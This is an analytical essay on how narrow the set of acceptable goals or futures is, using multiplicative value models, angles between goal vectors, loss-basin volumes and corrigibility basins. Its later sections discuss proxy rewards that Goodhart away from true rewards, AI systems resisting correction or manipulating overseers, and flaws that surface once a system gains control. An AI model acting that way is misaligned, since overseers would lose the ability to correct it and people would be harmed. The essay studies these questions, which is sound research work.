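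The product and the geometric mean rank futures in the same order for any given number of factors, but they differ in how much a flaw lowers the value. The six scores at the start of this section have a product of 0.021 and a geometric mean of 0.53. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by comparing gambles. A future has a value of 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of one of the best feasible futures and a 50% chance of extinction. Someone offered a 10% chance of one of the best feasible futures, with extinction otherwise, in exchange for the future with these six scores should accept if value is the product and refuse if it is the geometric mean. Flaws compound under both measures, so agreeing that they compound doesn't settle which measure is right.

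The evidence offered for the product doesn't settle the question either. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that personal wealth is roughly lognormally distributed, as it would be if many independent factors multiplied together. But any power of a lognormal quantity is also lognormal, so the distribution would have the same shape whether wealth were the product or its nth root. Their other example is a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to the median than to that of the best lives. This is good evidence against simple averaging, but it doesn't show that one factor near zero would remove nearly all the value.

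Multiplying scores also works poorly for futures that are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, calls it a major mistake to allow only positive factors, since a civilisation could spread suffering on a huge scale. Letting scores run from −1 to 1 wouldn't fix this, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one, so the model needs a different rule for bad outcomes.

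The same critique suggests that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. If the factors were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, 66 of them would be enough to produce that figure. With 200 independent factors, the average score per factor would have to be about 0.79, so the critique's figure implies a smaller loss per factor than the uniform toy model, where the average is 0.5.

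The number of factors also affects how much improving them could achieve. In *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum comments, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that if the future depends on many factors, most of them will still be wrong after any intervention, so worlds where things go well more robustly would matter far more. MacAskill replies that this is true for a hundred factors but maybe not for five. In the toy model, perfecting four of five factors raises the expected value from 3% to 50%, while perfecting 90 of a hundred still leaves it at about 0.1%.

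MacAskill also mentions improving the factors in a correlated way. Correlation alone would make a large difference, even if no factor improved on average. If all five scores were always equal, 13% of futures would have a product of at least 0.5, compared with 0.08% if the scores were independent. With a hundred equal scores, the share would be 0.7%.

### Half of what?

So far the passing mark for the product has been half of a perfect score, but Moorhouse and MacAskill use a different benchmark. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. When they present the toy model, however, they apply the label "best feasible" to the 99.9th percentile. With five factors, the choice gives three different results:

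| Benchmark | Its value | Share of futures with at least half of it |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect score | 1 | 0.08% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 1.5% |

These shares differ by a factor of about 20 and fall on either side of 1%, which Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest as a rough line between a narrow target and a broad one. The five-factor toy model is therefore a borderline case by their standard. If value were the geometric mean of the five scores instead of their product, about 35% of futures would have at least half the value of the 99.99th percentile.

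A benchmark set at the 99.99th percentile also keeps the share from falling below 0.01%, because that many futures reach the benchmark by definition, and acceptable futures need only half its value. With a hundred factors, the share is about 0.014%, compared with 7 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵ when the benchmark is a perfect score. But the percentile benchmark has by then dropped to about 10⁻²⁹, so a "mostly great" future would have almost none of the value of a perfect one.

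A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, asks whether this benchmark still works if most of the value of the future lies in the best 0.01% of futures. In the toy model, those futures contribute about 0.2% of the expected value when there are five factors and about 99.9% when there are a hundred. With a hundred factors, the benchmark would therefore leave out nearly all of the expected value.

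The result also depends on which futures the percentile covers. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future using all the ways things could go, but they measure the size of the target only among futures where people try no harder than today to reach the best outcome. The toy model uses one distribution for both. If one future in a thousand came from a successful effort to get everything right, the 99.99th percentile would be close to a perfect score. The share of undirected futures with at least half its value would then return to about 0.08% with five factors.

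### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't rest their case on the toy model alone. They also ask which moral views make the target narrow. They call a view "fussy" if it regards mostly great futures as very unlikely without more deliberate effort than today, and "easygoing" if it regards a wide range of futures as nearly as good as the best. (A fussy view doesn't imply that a great future is unlikely overall, because people might aim for it.)

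Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with little suffering, no war and a restored natural world. Most people would probably choose it over a gamble with a 10% chance of something even better and a 90% chance of extinction. They share this intuition, but argue that most plausible views conflict with it.

Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy for two reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. The resources would also have to go to almost exactly the best use, because Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses to be far better than the rest.

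As evidence, they cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak support for a claim about every possible use of matter, though they add that uncertainty about how unequal the uses are would by itself make the expected distribution very unequal.

On such a view, value is the product of just two factors, the share of resources used and how well they are used. If both were uniformly distributed, 15% of futures would be mostly great, which isn't a narrow target. The fussiness must therefore come from how rarely either factor is high. Many dimensions could still be the underlying cause. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if the value of a use were itself a product of many factors, it would be very unequally distributed.

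Other views place an upper bound on value. If the bound applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is tiny in comparison. A curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so these views behave like proportional ones and are fussy too. If the bound applies only to the difference humanity makes, it could be easier to approach. The common-sense utopia might get more than halfway to that bound if it is low enough.

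Whether such a view is easygoing depends on how it combines good and bad things. One option is to apply a bounded function to the goods, apply another to the bads, and add the results. Suppose that one star system of goods is enough to get halfway to the upper bound and that the view treats bads symmetrically. According to Forethought's essay, if one part in 10²² of a civilisation spread over 10²² stars were bad, the bads would add up to a whole star system's worth. That would cancel at least half of the maximum value, however good everything else was. The target is therefore narrow, even though the view in effect sets an extremely tight limit on only one dimension, the amount of bad things.

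The other option is to subtract the bads from the goods first and then apply the bounded function to the total. This works much more like an average. If a tenth of those 10²² star systems were bad and the rest good, the surplus would still be enormous and the future would be close to the upper bound. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this kind of view is probably easygoing, and it is the main view they leave open.

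They do think the view has serious problems. Suppose a vast number of good galaxies exactly cancels out a million bad ones, so the whole is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the future mostly great. The view can also favour extinction if bad outcomes have no lower bound, because even a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a great one.

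In the discussion below the summary, a commenter proposes multiplying people's average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. One more happy star system would then barely change the total, which removes the tipping problem. Someone replies that the idea comes from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and agrees that it removes the problem, but objects that the view must still count only the difference humanity makes, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation.

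Someone who is unsure which view is right must also combine the views. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, the common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, the average is 0.533, just enough to count as mostly great. They consider this calculation arbitrary because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. On the alternatives they find more plausible, the gap is larger on the unbounded view, which lowers the average. If the gap counted for only twice as much on that view, the average would be 0.4 and the same future would no longer count as mostly great.

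## Goals as directions: why random ones are almost at right angles

So far each goal has been a point with a setting or a score in every value dimension. A goal can also be a list of weights that set how much each of n quantities matters. Only the ratios between the weights affect what an agent does, so an agent that gives friendship a weight of 2 and novelty a weight of 1 makes the same choices as one that gives them 200 and 100. Such a goal is therefore a direction, and the angle between two directions measures how much the goals disagree.

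With many dimensions, the angle between two random directions is almost always close to 90 degrees. This supports the claim that random goals are bad, but in a milder form than the telephone number suggests, because a goal at right angles to human values is unrelated to them rather than opposed to them.

### Weights and angles

Suppose an outcome is a list of n amounts x₁, …, xₙ, and a goal is a linear utility function with weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ), which gives the outcome the value w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every outcome's value by that number, so it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes or of gambles between them. We can therefore divide each list of weights by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), which turns every goal into a point on a sphere of radius 1.

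The cosine of the angle between two goals u and w is then u₁w₁ + … + uₙwₙ. It is 1 if the goals are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

Linearity is less restrictive than it looks, because the xᵢ can be the probabilities of outcomes. Expected utility is always linear in these probabilities, however a goal values the outcomes themselves. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea for AI systems that learn by trial and error to collect reward. It describes a policy, a rule for how to act in each state, by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected total reward is linear in these frequencies, so a reward function is a direction too. The paper proves that the angle between two reward functions is zero exactly when both rank all policies in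 the same order.

Comparing reward functions by angle requires first removing the parts of each that no policy can affect. In the railway example from the first section, the AI system's scores differ from people's only for the collision. Adding the same number to all four scores in a list affects no choice, so the comparison should ignore each list's average. Subtracting the averages changes the cosine between the two lists from 0.77, which would suggest substantial agreement, to −0.13.

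### How close to a right angle

Let w be a fixed goal and let u be equally likely to point in any direction. Because u and −u are equally likely, their cosine with w has a mean of 0. Rotating the sphere doesn't change the distribution of u, so we can assume w points along the first axis. The cosine is then u₁. The squares u₁², …, uₙ² add up to 1 and all have the same mean, so each has a mean of 1/n. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√n.

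Vershynin's standard textbook, *High-Dimensional Probability*, derives the same result and proves that √n times the cosine approaches a standard normal distribution as n grows. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains the geometry by treating one of the two directions as the north pole. Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator, so the other direction is almost always close to perpendicular to the pole.

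For exact figures, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the angle θ, which is proportional to (sin θ)ⁿ⁻². Integrating it gives the following results, with an upper bound in the last column:

| n | Standard deviation of the cosine | Middle 95% of angles | Share of goals with a cosine above 0.5 | Upper bound on that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
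| 3 | 0.58 | 18° to 162° | 25% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 79° to 101° | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 88.9° to 91.1° | 2 × 10⁻⁶²⁷ | 10⁻⁵⁴³ |

The goals whose cosine with w is at least t form a spherical cap, the part of the sphere that a flat slice cuts off around w. *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) proves the bound in the table, e^(−nt²/2), with a picture for t up to about 0.71. The cap's share of the sphere equals the share of the solid ball inside the cone that joins the cap to the center. This cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²), centered on the middle of the flat slice. An n-dimensional ball's volume is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so the cone fills at most (1 − t²)^(n/2) of the original ball. This is at most e^(−nt²/2), because 1 − t² is never more than e^(−t²). Vershynin proves a version for every t, with an extra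 factor of 2.

At n = 100 the bound is about 70 times too high, but like the true share, it falls exponentially as n grows. For large n, each added dimension multiplies the true share by about √(1 − t²), which is 0.87 when t is 0.5. Requiring a cosine above 0.5 therefore shrinks the acceptable share about as fast as requiring a goal to fall within 87% of the range in every dimension.

### What an angle costs

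We can convert an angle into an amount of value only if we know which outcomes the agent can bring about. Suppose these outcomes form a ball of radius 1, and the outcome at its center has zero value under human values w. The best outcome by w is the point on the surface in the direction of w, with a value of 1. An agent that optimises u chooses the surface point in the direction of u. By human values, that point is worth u₁w₁ + … + uₙwₙ, which is the cosine of the angle θ between u and w. So optimising u achieves a fraction cos θ of the best possible value.

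An angle of 10 degrees reduces the value achieved by only 1.5%, 45 degrees by 29%, and 60 degrees by half. With a hundred dimensions, a random goal usually achieves between −0.2 and 0.2, where 1 is the best value. Half of random goals achieve a positive value, averaging 0.08, and the other half a negative value, averaging −0.08. About 16% achieve more than 0.1. Only one in 20 million achieves more than 0.5, and equally few fall below −0.5.

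With 10,000 dimensions, the average gain for the better half of goals drops to 0.008. Adding dimensions therefore makes disastrous goals less likely, to the same degree as excellent ones, if disaster means an outcome far below the center.

The geometry doesn't determine how good the center is. If the center is roughly the world as it is now, a random goal leaves things about as good as they are. If it is a typical arrangement of matter, there are no people in it, and a value near zero is already a catastrophe. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table even if one expects a random goal to lead to extinction and the other expects it to do little harm.

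### Feasible sets with corners

The rule that value equals the cosine depends on the feasible outcomes forming a ball. Suppose instead that an agent can set each of a hundred quantities anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the others, so that the feasible outcomes form a cube. It will set every quantity with a positive weight to 1 and every quantity with a negative weight to −1, so the sizes of the weights have no effect on what it does.

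Suppose human values give one quantity a weight of 30 and the other 99 a weight of 1 each. An AI system has the same weights, except that the 99 small ones are negative. The two goals have a cosine of 0.80, so in a ball the system would achieve 80% of the best value. In the cube it achieves 30 − 99 = −69, or −53% of the possible 129. If all its signs were correct, it would achieve 100% in the cube even with badly wrong proportions.

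For two random goals, using a cube instead of a ball makes little difference. If both sets of weights are independent normal draws, the standard deviation of the result with a hundred quantities is about 0.13 instead of 0.10. But sharp corners can turn near-indifference into the worst possible result, as in the railway example, where the feasible outcomes are the four switch settings and gambles between them. A cosine of −0.13 would mean a small loss in a ball, but there the system chooses the collision. Corners also appear when outcomes draw on a fixed budget.

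In the setting that Karwowski and colleagues study, the feasible set is always a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. A forum post with the same title as their paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent optimising a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward. In the interior, a step straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, provided the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the agent reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and this may lower the true reward. That can happen only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. If the feasible set were a ball, an agent starting at the center would never have this problem, because it would reach the best point for its proxy as soon as it reached the surface.

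Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such a decline occurs in small simulated worlds, including grids and branching trees. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward in different proportions, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard while tracking the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell below its earlier peak. That percentage depends on their choice of worlds and proxies, and a reward that fell from its peak may still have ended above its starting point. The experiment confirms that corners can turn a helpful proxy into a harmful one, but it doesn't measure how often a random goal would end up far below zero.

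### Weights that are never negative

All of this assumes that a random goal is equally likely to point in any direction. A commenter on the forum post, who accepts the geometry, calls this "an extremely dubious assumption". One reason to doubt the assumption is that it gives every weight an even chance of being negative. People want more friendship, truth and adventure, and a process that forms goals might get the proportions wrong without treating friendship as bad.

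Suppose every weight is the absolute value of an independent standard normal draw. Each weight then has a mean of √(2/π), so the products uᵢwᵢ have a mean of 2/π and their sum is about 2n/π. The squared weights have a mean of 1, so each list has a length of about √n. Dividing the sum by both lengths gives a cosine of about 2/π, or 0.64, for any large n. *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant*, a web page, confirms this with a simulation. Across 1,000 pairs in 100 dimensions, the average cosine was 0.639 with non-negative coordinates and 0.00043 without the restriction.

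In a ball, a random non-negative goal would therefore achieve about 64% of the best value, whether there are a hundred dimensions or a million. The cosine stays close to that figure, with a standard deviation of about 0.004 at n = 10,000. A passing mark of 0.6 would admit nearly every goal and a mark of 0.7 almost none, a sharp threshold like those for average errors and products.

The figure of 0.64 comes from the normal distribution. In general, the limit is 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of a weight divided by its mean. Weights that are uniform between 0 and 1 give 0.75. Weights that divide a fixed total at random, with all divisions equally likely, give 0.5. Requiring weights to be non-negative helps less when they tend to be more unequal.

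The same effect can appear unintentionally. Karwowski and colleagues rely on random rewards being nearly at right angles to ensure that their proxies cover a wide range of angles. However, they drew the rewards for most states from between −1 and 0. Two lists of such numbers have a cosine of about 0.75, because they share a sign. (Their later steps, which set some rewards to zero and remove the parts that no policy can affect, would change that figure.)

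Nearly all the similarity between two random non-negative goals comes from one shared direction, which gives every quantity the same positive weight, so that more of everything is better. Each goal has a cosine of about 0.80 with this direction, so the two goals have a cosine of about 0.80² = 0.64 with each other. Their departures from equal weights are still almost at right angles.

This agreement is only useful if people care about everything on the list. Suppose an AI system could value 10,000 quantities, and people care about a hundred of them and give the rest a weight of zero. If the system assigns random positive weights to all 10,000, its cosine with human values is about (2/π) × √(100/10,000), or 0.06. The system values everything people care about, but it spends nearly all its effort on the 9,900 quantities they don't care about. To avoid near-orthogonality this way, the process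 that forms the goal has to get the signs right and also leave out most of the quantities the system could have valued.

### A noisy copy of the right goal

A process that aims at human values but makes mistakes gives yet another result. Suppose the AI system's goal is w + e, where w is the true goal and e is an error of the same length in an independent random direction, so that half of what went into the goal is noise.

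If c is the cosine between w and e, the cosine between w and w + e is exactly √((1 + c)/2). With many dimensions, c is close to 0, so this second cosine is close to √(1/2), or 0.71. With a hundred dimensions, it falls between 0.63 and 0.77 about 95% of the time, and with 10,000, between 0.700 and 0.714. Near-orthogonality helps here because the error points almost entirely in directions that make no difference by human values, so it dilutes the goal without opposing it.

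This process would achieve at least 71% of the best value possible in a ball about half the time. With a hundred dimensions, only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ of all goal directions reach that level.

For an error r times as long as w, the cosine is about 1/√(1 + r²). It is 0.89 if the error is half as long, 0.45 if it is twice as long, and 0.10 if it is ten times as long. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect r. If each new dimension adds as much to the true goal as to the error, r stays constant. If people care equally about a hundred quantities, and the system makes an error as large as one of those weights on each of 10,000 quantities, then r is 10 and the system achieves about a tenth of the best value.

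*When is Goodhart catastrophic* analyses a related model, in which the proxy for each outcome is its true utility plus an independent error. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true utilities, strong optimisation goes wrong, because the outcomes with the highest proxy scores are mostly those with the largest errors. This doesn't happen if large errors are rare enough. A reviewer finds the independence assumption implausible, since people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains. The same objection applies to e, because we have no reason to expect an error caused by a systematic misunderstanding to point in a random direction.

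### The choice of units

The cosine also depends on the units of the quantities. Suppose one goal gives two quantities the weights 1 and 1, and another gives them 1 and −1, so their cosine is 0. If we measure the first quantity in units ten times as large, each unit is worth ten times as much, and the weights become (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine is then 0.98. Using the larger units for the second quantity instead makes it −0.98. Neither agent's preferences have changed, and scaling each list of weights to a length of 1 doesn't remove this dependence on units.

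Researchers who compare the internal representations of AI models face the same difficulty. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that a change of coordinates can alter a representation's cosine similarities without losing any of its information. The paper recommends relying on quantities that such changes don't affect.

The feasible set can determine which units to use when measuring angles between goals. If it is a stretched ball because some quantities can vary more than others, we can choose units that make it round. The cosine is then again the fraction of value achieved. But if random goals were equally likely to point in every direction in the old units, they no longer are in the new ones.

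Suppose one of a hundred quantities can vary ten times as far as each of the others, and two goals have independent normal weights in the original units. When the quantities are rescaled to make the feasible set round, the cosine between the goals has a standard deviation of about 0.35, as it would for random directions in eight dimensions. About 9% of pairs have a cosine above 0.5, compared with one in 20 million when all the quantities have the same range. Most of the agreement or disagreement between the goals comes from the quantity with the larger range.

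Even when the feasible set is known, the angle between two rewards depends on which situations are counted. In the LessWrong discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one of the researchers notes that their angle gives every state and action equal weight, whereas an agent meets some far more often than others. Two rewards can look very similar if the comparison covers mainly the situations that one particular policy produces. An earlier comment gives the example of the British reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. The reward and its purpose were closely aligned while people only hunted wild snakes, and the angle became large only when people began farming snakes to collect more of the reward.

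## Basins: regions defined by loss or by self-correction

Alignment researchers often call a region of acceptable goals a basin, but the word has two meanings. A loss basin is the set of points around a minimum where the loss, which measures how bad an error is, stays below a given level. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a correction process ends at the target.

The two can differ greatly in size. Suppose a goal has a single coordinate x between −2 and 2, the loss is (x² − 1)², and the target is at x = 1. If the loss may be at most 0.01, x must lie between about 0.95 and 1.05, which is 2.5% of the range. But if a process keeps moving x downhill, every positive starting point ends at 1, so the basin of attraction covers half the range. (Negative starting points end at −1, which has the same loss but isn't the target.)

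### How volume depends on the permitted loss

If a goal's loss is the sum of its squared errors, x₁² + … + xₙ², the goals with a loss of at most ε form a ball of radius √ε. This ball is the loss basin, and its volume is proportional to (√ε)ⁿ, or ε^(n/2).

Errors can also matter more in some dimensions than in others. If the loss is ½(h₁x₁² + … + hₙxₙ²), where each hᵢ is positive and measures how sharply the loss curves in dimension i, the basin is a stretched ball with a volume of

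(2πε)^(n/2) / (Γ(n/2 + 1) × √(h₁ × … × hₙ)).

The curvatures change the volume but not the exponent of ε. Close to a minimum, any smooth loss that curves upwards in every direction has approximately this form.

The exponent is n/2 rather than n because the loss is the square of the distance, so an error of √ε produces a loss of only ε. A permitted loss of 0.01 therefore allows an error of 0.1 in one dimension. If the loss were the distance itself, the same limit would allow an error of only 0.01, and a ten-dimensional basin would be ten billion times smaller.

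If the loss depends on only k of the n coordinates, the others can take any value in the goal space. They contribute a constant factor to the volume, and the exponent becomes k/2. The table shows what happens in a hundred dimensions when the permitted loss is halved:

| Loss near the minimum | Exponent of ε | Halving ε divides the volume by |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 | 10³⁰ |
| Squared distance | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
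| Fourth power of distance | 25 | 34 million |
| Squared distance in ten coordinates only | 5 | 32 |

The last two rows are degenerate minima, where the loss has no curvature in at least one direction. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with such minima, replaces n/2 with the learning coefficient λ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines λ as the exponent in V(ε) ~ ε^λ as ε approaches zero, where V(ε) is the volume of the basin. If the loss curves in every direction, λ equals n/2, so 2λ serves as an effective dimension.

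A small case shows how λ can be lower. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right output is always zero. Its loss is a²b², with a and b each between −1 and 1. This loss is zero along both axes, and it stays below ε when |ab| is at most √ε. If |a| is below √ε, then b can have any value. Otherwise |b| can be at most √ε/|a|. Averaging over all values of a gives an acceptable share of

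√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The logarithm grows too slowly to affect the exponent, so λ is 1/2, while n/2 is 1. With ε = 0.0001, about 5.6% of the square is acceptable. For the ordinary loss a² + b², the share is 0.008%, about 700 times smaller.

### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose applied these ideas to real networks. They asked how likely one would be to get a trained network by drawing all its parameters from the initialisation distribution, the random distribution used to set their starting values before training. They worked in the network's parameter space, whose coordinates are not value dimensions.

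Their region consists of networks that behave almost like the trained one. They measure the difference in behavior by KL divergence, in nats, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. They move from the trained network in a random direction and find the distance at which the divergence reaches a cutoff, which is the region's radius in that direction. They repeat this in many directions and average the nth power of the radius to get the region's volume. To turn the volume into a probability, they weight each part of the region by the initialisation distribution.

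This simple average nearly always comes out far too low. A high-dimensional region can extend much further in a few directions than in the rest. Those few directions contribute most of the volume, but a random sample almost never includes them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often and correct for the extra sampling. They identify these directions from information that Adam, a common training algorithm, already records.

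For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one from the initialisation distribution is one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), or about 12 orders of magnitude for each of its 31 million parameters. Some of this improbability probably comes from the region's location rather than its narrowness, since the initialisation distribution gives little weight to parameters that have moved far during training.

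Scherlis and Belrose's estimate is best read as a lower bound. Their method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume noticeably, but it can greatly underestimate it, so the true probability could be much higher. They say it is unclear how close their estimate is to the truth.

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cutoff and found that the volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, as it would for a quadratic loss. On that trend, loosening the cutoff from 0.01 nats to 1 nat would raise the probability by 31 million orders of magnitude, but it would still be about one in 10^(3.3 × 10⁸). Other researchers who measured λ for the training loss found values below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their result differs because they used KL divergence, or because the initialisation distribution limits how much the flat directions can contribute.

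These figures are not estimates of the share of acceptable networks, because the region contains only networks that nearly reproduce one model's predictions, and many others could be just as good. Some of those others are the same network with its weights rearranged, since swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of a thousand units has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ such arrangements. Counting them all would reduce the exponent of 360 million by only 2,567, so any large correction would have to come from networks that behave differently and are still acceptable. Training also reached this region even though it is so small.

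Networks that fit their training data can also differ in volume. Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers, one of which they had "poisoned" by training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fit the ordinary training data, but at the end of training the poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume. A random draw of parameters is therefore not equally likely to produce every behavior that fits the data.

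The ε^(n/2) rule may also fail further from a minimum. Bae and Jeong (2026) studied networks with about 2,500 parameters in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*. They estimated how much low-loss volume remained at several distances from each trained network, after correcting for the growth of a sphere with its radius. In a quadratic bowl, the rate at which this volume contracts, divided by the distance, cannot rise as the distance grows, but in their networks it rose and then fell.

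Most of the contraction happened in an inner range of distances. It was sharper when examples with different labels were more mixed in the training data. With heavily randomised labels, the low-loss volume expanded again over part of the range. So the curvature at a minimum isn't enough to predict the size of a basin with a generous loss limit, at least in small networks. We don't know whether large language models behave the same way.

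### The claim that safe policies have no volume

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the much stronger claim that the set of robustly safe policies has measure zero, meaning that it has no volume. If so, a random draw would have no chance of producing such a policy, even in a space with few dimensions, and all these exponents would be irrelevant.

Yao calls a policy ε-robustly safe if, for every input x, no input less than ε away from x produces a catastrophic output. Here ε is a distance between inputs, not a permitted loss. Since x can be any input, and every input is less than ε away from itself, the definition only requires that no input produces a catastrophic output, whatever the size of ε.

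The proof uses a different definition, in which ε does matter. It concerns ReLU networks, a common type of neural network whose output is made up of linear pieces. A policy's safety margin is the smallest distance from any input to the boundary where the network's output switches between safe and unsafe. A robustly safe policy must have a margin of at least ε.

Yao then assumes, for contradiction, that the safe policies have positive volume. A theorem of Lebesgue then implies that there is a density point, a safe parameter setting around which safe settings fill nearly all of any sufficiently small ball. The margin changes continuously with the parameters and usually has a non-zero gradient, so a small step in the right direction lowers it. Yao concludes that every ball around the density point contains an unsafe setting, and takes this as the contradiction.

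The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the required margin is 0.2 and the margin at the density point is 0.3. A tiny step might lower the margin to 0.299, but reaching 0.2 takes a larger step. Because the margin is continuous, it stays above 0.2 throughout some ball around the point, and a ball has positive volume. In general, a strict inequality on a continuous function defines an open set, which has positive volume unless it is empty.

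Finding an unsafe setting in every ball wouldn't produce a contradiction either, because a density point allows exceptions as long as they fill a negligible part of the ball. For example, removing every fraction from a line leaves its length unchanged, even though every interval of the line contains fractions.

A very small ReLU network refutes the theorem. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, its output is the larger of wx + b and zero, and an output above 1 is catastrophic. If w and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the policy is safe for every input unless w + b exceeds 1, so 87.5% of policies are safe. If policies must also be safe for inputs up to 0.1 outside the range, which gives a margin of 0.1, 85% are still safe.

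Safe policies would have measure zero if safety required some output to equal an exact value, or if no policy were safe. Yao argues elsewhere in the paper that safety rules depend on real-world context missing from the training data. If the network can't observe something that determines the right output, perhaps no policy is safe in every case. That would be a serious problem, but it wouldn't come from the geometry of the parameter space, and the proof doesn't use this argument.

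Yao's experiment suggests that acceptable policies occupy a positive volume. Of 50,000 randomly sampled linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 0.01, whereas a measure-zero set would be expected to contain none. The result shows only that acceptable policies were rare for this threshold and sampling method, though Yao presents it as support for the theorem. The experiment also uses a looser standard than the theorem, which allows no catastrophic outputs.

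Another theorem in the paper states that a training path will almost never meet the safe set. Measure zero alone doesn't guarantee this, since a sheet with no thickness has no volume, yet a path across a room can easily pass through it. A path generically misses a set only if the set has at least two dimensions fewer than the space, as a thread does in a room. Yao's proof assumes as an axiom that the safe set meets this condition.

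The paper also counts policies instead of measuring volume. A policy that answers yes or no to every combination of m binary inputs gives 2^m answers, so if only one complete set of answers is safe, the safe share of policies is 2^(−2^m). This is the box from earlier with p = 1/2 and n = 2^m. With ten inputs, the share is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹. This result assumes that every answer is critical. If only ten of the 1,024 input combinations had a dangerous answer, the safe share would be 2^(−10), or one in 1,024.

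### When correction enlarges the target

A basin of attraction can be much larger than the region of acceptable final goals. For example, a goal might have one coordinate between 0 and 1, with a target of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05. Suppose people repeatedly correct the AI system, and each round halves any error of at most 0.4. Larger errors persist, perhaps because the system resists correction. A goal that starts at 0.9 then moves to 0.7, 0.6 and finally 0.55, which is within tolerance. If every goal in the basin counts as acceptable, the acceptable share p rises from 10% to 80%.

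If each of a hundred dimensions has its own limit of this kind, the acceptable share rises from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Correction makes the region 90 orders of magnitude larger, but its share is still pⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows.

The result changes if one property determines whether correction works in every dimension. Suppose one of the hundred coordinates measures the system's willingness to accept correction. If that coordinate is within tolerance, people can correct the other 99, however far off they are. The acceptable share is then 10%, and adding more correctable dimensions doesn't reduce it.

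The best-known argument for a broad basin comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that a corrigible AI system, meaning one that helps its overseer correct it, doesn't need to share the overseer's preferences exactly. Even if it understood those preferences only approximately, it would know that the overseer wants the approximation to improve. An agent with a fixed, slightly distorted goal would instead build successors with the same distortion.

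In Christiano's view, an "entire neighborhood of possible preferences" leads to the same basin. He compares corrigible systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, who stay on course unless they jump to a different part of the landscape. This explains why errors might shrink, but not how much of the goal space the neighborhood covers.

The size of the basin depends on how many separate conditions corrigibility involves. A system might have to accept shutdown, report its own mistakes and avoid manipulating its overseers, among other things. With ten independent conditions that each hold for half of all goals, only one goal in 1,024 would be in the basin. That is a far larger share than if a hundred values had to be exactly right, but it still shrinks exponentially as the number of conditions grows.

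A single unstable direction can also reduce the basin to measure zero. Suppose errors halve each round in 99 directions and grow by 10% in the hundredth. Only goals with exactly zero error in the hundredth direction then reach the target. An error in that direction that starts at 0.001 exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 after 42 rounds. If each direction had an independent 99% chance of being stable, the chance that all hundred were stable would be only 37%. Independence is doubtful, because a system that wants people to fix its mistakes would presumably want this for most kinds of mistake.

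### Errors that correction can't reach

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a forum essay, argues that correction will stall because engineers can only fix problems that they can detect and understand. Once they have fixed those, the remaining flaws appear only when conditions change, for instance after the system has gained more control, learned from many projects and thought hard about its own motives.

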